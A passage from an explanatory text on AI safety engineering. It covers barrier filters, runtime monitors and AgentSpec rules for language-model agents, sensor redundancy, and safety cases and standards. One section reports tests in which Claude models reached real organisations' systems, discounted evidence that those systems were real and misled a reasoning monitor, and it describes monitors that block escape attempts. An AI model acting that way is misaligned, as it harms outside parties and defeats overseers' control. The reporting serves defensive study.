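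For the warehouse vehicle, let r be the distance to a person standing still, v the speed and u the acceleration, which is negative during braking. Ignoring the 0.3 s delay, the brakes need v²/4 metres, so the engineers can use h = r − v²/4. This changes at a rate of −v − vu/2. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ 2h/v − 2.

At 2 m/s and 3 m from the person, h is 2 and the vehicle may keep its speed but not accelerate. If it is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 2 m away, it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 m it must brake fully, at 2 m/s². With α = 4, the filter would let the vehicle keep its speed until it is 1.5 m away and then brake more abruptly. With either value of α, the vehicle could creep very close to the person, so the engineers should subtract a minimum gap from r.

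Hobbs and colleagues compared barrier filters with Simplex in a simulation of a car heading for a wall. The car started at rest 1.75 units from the wall, and its main controller demanded full acceleration throughout. With acceleration and braking both limited to 1 unit, the car can reach a speed of at most about 1.32 units, halfway to the wall, and still stop in time. All the methods updated ten times a second and kept the car within similar ranges of position and speed. The barrier filters intervened more gradually but were slightly more cautious. In one Simplex version, a predicted braking path crossed the wall because the prediction started one step ahead. Hobbs and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, which has the same purpose as the vehicle's extra 0.2 m.

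A barrier filter can also fail because no command satisfies both its safety condition and the machine's physical limits. On a wet floor, for example, the safety condition may require braking at 2 m/s² when the tyres can deliver only 1 m/s². Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Their method identifies states in which a suitable command exists, so engineers can keep the system within them. A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters create unwanted resting points and endless cycles, which could leave a vehicle stuck behind a shelf.

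### Rules for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has no stopping distance, but some of its actions are just as hard to reverse. A monitor has to check an email before the agent sends it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a language for writing such checks. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. One example reads:

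```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent transfers money, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. The exclamation mark means "not", so for anyone else it asks the user to confirm. This adds little protection if the user approves everything. Other rules can stop the agent, run a chosen action or ask the language model to reconsider, but the last option depends on the model's judgement. As with the refund code, the rule doesn't check payments that reach the bank by another route.

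The researchers tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot with instructions from ten categories of hazard. Without the rules, the robot carried out 78.57% of the instructions that would break or drop something and 28.57% of those that would cause a fire hazard. With 12 rules covering 250 dangerous cases, it carried out none of the hazardous instructions in any category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, or by about one completed task in 13. Checking the rules' conditions took about 1 millisecond, while an average run took 9.82 seconds.

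The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. Some rules can still handle cases nobody described. The rule against spills lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring liquid on anything else. This protects a new kind of laptop, but it also prevents the robot from watering a plant missing from the list.

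For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers found 58 of these harmless and let them run, so about one in six were false alarms. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in the category for side-channel leaks.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1, an older model, had more gaps. They stopped 87.26% of risky programs in the code test and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some covered the files named in the examples but missed similar ones. One banned all pouring, and another stopped the car suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Newer models would probably write better rules, but any author would have to guess the meaning of a vague instruction such as "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results".

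AgentSpec checks the agent's next step, while *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability of a later violation. It does this by learning from records of earlier runs how often one kind of situation leads to another. For example, if 30% of past runs that opened customer records and then an outside website ended in a leak, the monitor could intervene before the agent writes anything. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the method attaches statistical bounds to its warnings, which hold only if new runs resemble the old ones.

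### Monitoring the assumptions

All these methods can fail if the model of the environment is wrong. In the water-tank shield's model, for example, the level never falls by more than 1 litre a second. If the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres a second, the observations contradict the model, and the shield then allows every action. This happens because Alshiekh and colleagues' construction guarantees safety only where the model holds, so it treats a contradiction of the model as a win for the system. Engineers therefore need a separate alarm for observations that are impossible under the model.

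The warehouse engineers can monitor many of their assumptions directly. Besides the light sensor that stops the vehicle in dim aisles, they can add a scale that refuses loads above 500 kg. The vehicle can also measure its deceleration each time it brakes. If the deceleration is 1.4 m/s² instead of the expected 2 m/s², the vehicle can limit its speed until someone has inspected the floor and the brakes. This check detects a slippery patch only after the vehicle has braked on it, so the vehicle should test its brakes gently while nobody is near.

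Sensors can fail too, so engineers can compare them with one another. If a laser scanner detects an object where the camera's network reports an empty aisle, the vehicle should slow down without waiting to find out which is right. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range. These checks matter for the fallback as well as for normal operation. Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if the navigation unit were faulty, so it doesn't act when a system it depends on has failed.

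Checking whether a camera picture is familiar is harder. The network gives an answer for every picture, including kinds that were not in its training data. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can measure how far the network's internal description of a new picture lies from its descriptions of the training pictures, and raise an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. If the engineers set the threshold so that 1% of familiar pictures exceed it, the vehicle would have 360 false alarms an hour at ten pictures a second. They could require three alarms in a row, but this delays a real alarm by 0.2 s, in which the vehicle travels 0.4 m. Consecutive pictures are also so similar that a false alarm on one often repeats on the next.

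Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar pictures, and it would miss some at any practical threshold. If the network learned to ignore the difference between a kneeling worker in a dark jacket and a box, its internal descriptions of the two may be almost identical. Methods that estimate how probable a picture is can also fail. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of pictures they were trained on. The network can also be wrong about a familiar-looking picture, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that its answer is right.

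### Tests that were not isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which an unmonitored assumption failed. Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems and were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a fourth incident and concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

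The safety of these tests depended on the environment being isolated, which a program could have checked by trying to reach an outside address before each run. Anthropic acknowledged in July that checking all access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It has also built a monitor for its own tests that blocks an action if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person.

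Anthropic later checked which monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that screen a released model for cyberattacks would have blocked all three, and those that screen autonomous actions in its products would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed one, because the model's statements that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor too. Replaying known incidents is an easy test because the developers already know what went wrong, so even catching all three is weak evidence that a monitor would catch a new kind of failure.

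Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records but left out a set that contained the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million records used a simple filter to select 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

### When monitoring fails

The monitor that relied on the model's account had the same fault as the system it monitored. The warehouse vehicle could have this problem too. If its switch gets the distance from the camera's network and the network misses a person, the switch never acts. Simplex protects people from a bad planner, but not from errors in a detector that both controllers share. Adding a laser scanner helps most if its failures are independent of the camera's. If the camera and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000 independently, both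 miss the same person in one case in a million. If the scanner instead misses a tenth of the people the camera misses, perhaps because dark clothing affects both, that rises to one in 10,000.

An accurate alarm can still come too late. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the decision module and the safety controller run in every cycle. An operating system fault can stop either one. If the vehicle's computer freezes for 0.4 s, the vehicle travels 0.8 m between checks, and the 0.2 m margin is far too small. Engineers can add a separate circuit that applies the brakes if the computer's regular signal stops, but they must allow for the time this takes when they set the switch point.

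Some systems have no action that is safe everywhere. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, but it may be able to circle in a safe place. A spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Robotaxis can stop, but in the San Francisco power cut the cars waiting for confirmation added to the traffic jams. An agent that halts after taking money from one account and before paying it into another may leave things worse than if it had finished. Designers have to choose a fallback for each stage of a task, and if a stage has none, the system needs to confirm before it starts that it can finish.

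False alarms can make people switch off a monitor that works. While engineers were developing Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably cause pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. Pilots can still turn it off or choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying. Reviewers can also leave a monitor on but ignore its warnings. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives.

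An unnecessary intervention matters less in a warehouse than in a fighter jet, so the warehouse owner can accept more of them. But 20 false stops an hour, at 10 seconds each, would take up about 6% of the vehicle's working time, and staff might bypass the monitor. The engineers could allow for this by limiting the vehicle to 0.5 m/s whenever the monitor is off, because at that speed it needs only 0.21 m to stop on a dry floor.

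## Weighing the costs and assembling the safety case

The warehouse owner could pay for a proof of the braking software, a longer trial of the network, a second sensor, a monitor for wet floors, or all of these. Each takes money or time, and some make the vehicle slower. The owner also has to justify the result to people who took no part in the decision, such as an insurer, a safety inspector and the staff who walk in the aisles.

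### Choosing what to prove, test or monitor

Bensalem and colleagues collect the criteria that researchers commonly set for safety-critical AI. They include formal verification before use, statistical tests where verification doesn't scale, and monitoring during operation. Such a list doesn't settle which method suits which hazard. Engineers can decide that in six steps:

1. Rank the hazards by severity. One crushed foot outweighs many late deliveries.
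2. Try to remove the worst hazards altogether. A fence between the vehicle and the packing tables works without a neural network.
3. For each remaining hazard, try to write a requirement that a program could evaluate.
4. If only part of the hazard fits such a requirement, split it and treat the parts separately.
5. For each part, compare the available methods by the strength of the guarantee, the effort, the delay before use, the lost performance and the work to repeat after an update.
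6. Choose the cheapest method that is strong enough, and make somebody responsible for checking each of its assumptions.

For the vehicle, the first four steps might lead to these choices.

| Hazard, worst first | Can engineers specify it? | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle hits a person | Partly: the brake command and stopping distance, but not "person" | Prove the braking, run trials of the detection, monitor the floor and the light |
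| A pallet falls on somebody | Yes, as a limit on acceleration for each kind of load | Find the limit in tests, then enforce it in software |
| The vehicle blocks the fire exit | Yes, as an area on the map | Prove that the route planner never plans a stop there, and alert staff after an emergency stop |
| Staff lose patience and bypass the monitor | No | Interview staff and count the overrides |

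For the shop's refund agent, the choice might be a proof of the £200 limit and a regular review of sampled conversations.

The fifth step is a comparison of costs.

| Method | Strongest result | Delay before use | Lost performance | Rework after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about ordinary software | Covers every input the model allows | Days to weeks with AI, plus time to review the specification | Usually none | Repair the proof if the code or requirement changes |
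| Proof about a network | Covers small changes to chosen pictures | Seconds to minutes per picture | Lower accuracy, if developers train the network to be provable | Repeat for every new network |
| Trial | Limits the failure rate for the tested mix of situations | 60 days for 30,000 encounters | None | Repeat, unless the old evidence still applies |
| Runtime monitor | Intervenes whenever a measurable condition fails | Short, once a safe fallback exists | False stops | Often none, if the monitor doesn't rely on the updated part |

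Redoing a proof can take longer than writing it. Suppose a proof takes ten days and each monthly update means redoing half of it. The eleven updates in the first year then take 55 days. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says this is normal when people write the proofs, since a changed requirement forces them to repeat much of the verification. It argues that AI makes verification worth the effort, because a developer who produces code at AI speed needs a machine to check it. Its evidence is a project by one formal methods specialist, so an ordinary software team may find the work harder. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries are better evidence that verification now takes less effort, but they don't cover years of maintenance.

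Engineers can save money by searching for faults before they try to prove that none exist, because a failed proof costs more than tests that would have exposed the same fault. In the development process that Bensalem and colleagues describe, a team first searches for inputs that make the network fail and for decisions whose explanations make no sense to people. The team starts formal verification only when these searches find nothing more.

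Model checking is another option that takes less effort than a full proof. A program explores every state that a finite model can reach. For the vehicle, the engineers could round the distance to one of 65 values and the speed to one of 21, and add three driving modes and a wet or dry floor. That gives 65 × 21 × 3 × 2 = 8,190 states, which a computer can check almost instantly. The result doesn't cover the speeds and distances between the rounded values. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that model checking gives perhaps 80% of the confidence of a full proof for 20% of the effort. The post adds that this may no longer hold, because automated provers improved so much in the summer of 2026. If a full proof takes little more effort than a model check, there is less reason to accept the gaps in coverage.

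### Where monitoring is the better buy

Pre-release checks are unreliable for systems that change too often or face opponents who are too inventive. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure.

For agents built on language models, only runtime monitoring has a demonstrated record in production, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. Its guarantees extend just one or a few steps ahead. None of the approaches is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the request without also making the agent less useful.

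The last of these is easy to underestimate. If a monitor wrongly blocks 2% of an agent's harmless actions and a task takes 20 actions, the agent gets through the task without a wrong block only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. The review also cites a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which stopping most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, an agent that can't issue a forbidden refund may simply give up, leaving the customer's complaint unresolved. The company therefore has to measure safely completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

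Experts in AI security also prioritise practical controls over proof. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports rankings by more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. Formal verification of security properties came ninth for importance and was not among the six priorities that participants judged most cost-effective. Rules for what agents may access came third for importance. A risk-management framework for agents came tenth for importance but fourth for cost-effectiveness.

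These are a small group's opinions about security, so they don't show how useful proof would be for a braking system. The paper also discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. Still, the ranking fits the pattern in the table of methods. A permission system limits many kinds of damage at once, while a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down.

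Proof is easier to justify when an attack could do exceptional damage and the owner can keep the system fixed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends that data centres protecting AI models from hostile states use formal methods, strict partitions and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND proposes such centres for national security and emergency response. The same restrictions would hamper an online shop, because its agent has to exchange messages with customers, banks and suppliers.

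### The price of a larger stopping zone

A cautious assumption makes every trip take longer. Suppose people step into each metre of aisle ten times an hour, the vehicle stops whenever somebody does so within its stopping zone, and each stop delays it by 10 seconds. At 2 m/s, the vehicle covers 7.2 km in an hour of driving. Over that distance, it stops 18 times with a 1.8 m zone and 64 times with a 6.4 m zone.

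| Conditions covered | Speed | Stopping zone | Stops in 7.2 km | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, people standing still | 2 m/s | 1.8 m | 18 | 63 minutes |
| Dry floor, people approaching | 2 m/s | 3.9 m | 39 | 67 minutes |
| Wet floor, people approaching, new long-range camera | 2 m/s | 6.4 m | 64 | 71 minutes |
| Wet floor, people approaching, present camera | 1.3 m/s | 3.9 m | 60 | 102 minutes |

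The 1.8 m zone gives the fastest deliveries but isn't suitable for a warehouse where people walk. To cover wet floors as well, the owner has to pay for a new camera or accept trips that take over an hour and a half.

It would be cheaper to have staff mop only while the vehicle is parked. A 3.9 m zone is then enough at full speed, and the present camera covers that distance. The trip takes about 36 minutes less than it would at 1.3 m/s. Somebody may still spill a drink, so the vehicle needs its brake check and a slower mode for wet patches, but it will rarely use them. Changing the cleaning rota saves more time here than any improvement to the proof could, because the wet floor accounts for most of the extra distance.

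The owner should also count the harm that caution causes. If a vehicle stops 64 times an hour, staff may be tempted to push pallets by hand, which injures people too. A calculation that covers only collisions with the vehicle leaves out those injuries.

### When two safeguards fail together

The owner will accept at most one missed person in 10,000 encounters. Suppose the camera's network misses one person in 1,000 and the backup laser scanner misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, the vehicle misses somebody with probability

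1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,

which is ten times better than the owner requires.

Now suppose that 10% of the camera's failures have a cause that also disables the scanner. Both might share a power supply, or dust might cover both. In the other 90%, the scanner still fails one time in 100. The probability becomes

1/1,000 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or about one in 9,200. The vehicle now fails the owner's requirement. At 500 encounters a day, it would miss somebody about every 18 days instead of every 200.

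A better scanner would hardly help, because the shared causes would still disable it. Even one that never failed on its own would leave a rate of one in 10,000. If the engineers instead reduced the proportion of failures due to shared causes from 10% to 1%, perhaps by separating the power supplies and cleaning the lenses every morning, the rate would fall to about one in 50,000 with the original scanner.

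Ordinary trials reveal such shared causes slowly. In 30,000 encounters, the camera fails about 30 times. If the scanner works all 30 times, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 10% of such cases. Causing failures deliberately is quicker. The engineers can cut the camera's power, blow dust at the front of the vehicle or put test dummies in dark clothing, then see whether the scanner still responds. These tests can expose a shared cause that somebody has thought of, but they don't measure how often it will occur in the warehouse.

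A second layer of protection helps an agent less if it can fail for the same reasons as the first. If one language model approves a payment and a copy of that model reviews the approval, a misleading invoice may cause both to make the same mistake. A payment limit enforced in code fails for different reasons, so it adds more protection than a third copy of the model would.

### Claim, argument and evidence

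A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to write safety cases. Engineers now also write them for railways, medical devices and autonomous vehicles.

A claim is a statement that somebody could dispute. Evidence is what people can inspect, such as proofs, trial records and brake measurements. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, "The network detected 9,990 of 10,000 people in the trial" is evidence for the claim "It will detect people equally often in this warehouse." Connecting the two requires showing that the trial included the same mix of people, postures and lighting as the warehouse. A reviewer will usually find more to question in that argument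 than in the count.

The main claim in the safety case might be that the vehicle fails to stop in time for a person in at most one in 10,000 encounters when it runs software version 4.2 in this warehouse, on a dry floor, in at least 200 lux, with a load of at most 500 kg and people walking no faster than 1.5 m/s. Smaller claims support this main claim.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
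|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stops in time for anyone it detects at 3.9 m or more | The zone covers the delay, the braking and the person's approach | The stopping-distance proof and brake tests | Worn brakes, or people who run |
| The software brakes whenever either sensor reports a person | The proof covers every path through the code | A certificate and a list of assumptions | A frozen computer, or a fault in the wiring |
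| At least one sensor detects nearly everyone | Each sensor covers most of the other's failures | Trials, and tests with deliberately caused failures | A cause that disables both sensors |
| People rarely step out inside the stopping zone | Mirrors, floor markings and slower driving near shelves reduce the danger | Video records of where people enter the aisles | A new shelf layout |
| The vehicle notices when its operating conditions no longer hold | Sensors check the light, the load and the braking | Tests of each sensor and alarm | A condition that nobody thought to measure |

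The owner can divide the permitted failures among the causes. One in 10,000 is 100 per million encounters. If the shared causes are down to 1%, both sensors miss about 20 people per million. The owner might then allow 40 for people who step out too close, 20 for weak braking and 10 for computer or wiring faults. The total is 90 per million, which is within the limit. Multiplying the probabilities for the camera and the scanner required independence, but adding probabilities does not, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

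The braking proof uses none of this allowance as long as its assumptions hold, so the allowance is divided among the ways they could fail. Each share of it needs its own evidence. To support a rate of 20 failures per million encounters by trial alone, at 95% confidence, the owner would need 150,000 encounters without a failure. Brake measurements can provide enough evidence sooner because the vehicle can record one at every stop.

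The safety case also needs higher confidence in each limit than in all of them together. If four separate limits each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%. Guaranteeing 95% overall requires 98.75% for each limit, which raises the number of failure-free encounters needed from about 3/p to about 4.4/p, where p is the permitted failure rate.

A well-organised case also reduces rework. If the manufacturer replaces the network, the engineers have to gather new evidence about detection, but the stopping-distance proof still applies. If the owner moves the shelves, the proof and the detection trials may both remain valid, but the video records are no longer useful.

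### A certificate for an agent

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose certifying agents before banks, insurers and hospitals deploy them. A company first defines an operational envelope, which lists the agent's permitted actions, its fields of work, the safety rules and regulations it must follow, and how independently it may act. Software then derives test scenarios from a formal description of the industry. For a rule with a threshold of $10,000, for example, it creates cases just below and just above that amount. The resulting certificate applies to one version of the agent and gives a verdict of Approved, Conditional or Rejected.

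The envelope has four levels of independence. At the lowest, the agent only makes suggestions and a person approves every action. At the highest, it acts alone and reports afterwards. Each higher level requires more scenarios and a higher pass mark. A company with weak evidence can therefore start at the lowest level and collect records while people still make the decisions.

Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank that ran an agent alongside its normal process to screen new customers. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but failed to match two names with a UN sanctions list, because a faulty conversion rule had removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A safety case that covered only the agent's reasoning would have missed this fault. Vietnamese law makes the bank liable for a missed match, whoever supplied the agent.

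In the pilot study, the generated scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for the usual method of inventing typical customers. They also covered more than scenarios produced by just asking a language model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the requirements had no scenario, so anyone who reads "Approved" on such a certificate should ask for the list of requirements it leaves out.

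### What laws and standards require

Safety engineers surveyed in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) were already worried about machine learning, which was then less common in their products. They considered existing standards largely inadequate for it and based their own decisions mostly on expert opinion and experience from earlier projects. Several laws and standards have since filled part of the gap.

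Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article doesn't define an appropriate level or require mathematical proof.

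The 2024 Act set its rules for most high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, to start on 2 August 2026, and its rules for AI in products already covered by certain other EU safety laws to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current text for the date that applies.

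The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists a human or works in a team with one. Applicants must show that the data, the training and the finished model meet their requirements within stated operating conditions. EASA accepts formal methods as one source of evidence, for example about robustness, but doesn't require them.

Car makers already had ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a full safety case and an independent assessment. It lists many topics that the case must address, but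 it sets no maximum crash rate and lets developers choose their methods.

None of these four documents requires a formal proof, but some rules outside AI do. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, requires developers to describe the design formally and prove that its parts correspond, though few developers attempt this level.

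Tuan and Sanyal find that businesses using agents have no equivalent of DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that requires more thorough tests as the consequences of failure grow more serious. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, classifies AI in financial services as high-risk and requires compliance by September 2027. But Tuan and Sanyal point out that such rules generally specify what a company must verify, not how. Bensalem and colleagues made the same complaint about safety standards in 2023. A company can therefore satisfy the wording of a rule with strong or weak evidence, and somebody has to be able to tell the difference.

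### Signs of a weak case

A reviewer doesn't have to repeat every proof and trial to find serious problems. Several are visible from the documents.

- **The main claim has no limits.** "The vehicle is safe" leaves out the software version, the place, the conditions and the permitted failure rate, so no evidence could refute it.
- **A proof comes without its assumptions.** *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a reader needs to know about a proof: the property, the model, the assumptions, the simplifications, and how the formal description corresponds to the system in use.
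- **A passed check replaces a judgement about meaning.** *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) gives the example of a machine-checked result about a problem that underlies some modern encryption. The formal statement used its own local definition of "NP-hard". An expert has to compare that definition with the usual one.
- **Somebody has multiplied failure rates without evidence of independence.** One in 100,000 may really be one in 9,200.
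- **The evidence is about an earlier version.** Trials of last year's network support a claim about this year's only if the case explains why they still apply.
- **An AI wrote the argument and nobody else checked it.** *Accountable partial understanding* accepts AI help in producing evidence, as long as others can inspect that evidence independently. A fluent paragraph that describes a proof is worth much less than the proof.
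- **Only the seller has seen the records.** Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A buyer can ask for raw trial data, or for a reviewer whose fee doesn't depend on approval.
- **The case mentions no failures.** Thirty thousand encounters usually include some near misses. If the file contains none, the testers may not have recorded them.
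- **Nobody has the authority to stop the vehicle.** An alarm about weak brakes protects people only if the supervisor on duty may take the vehicle out of service, even on the busiest day before Christmas.
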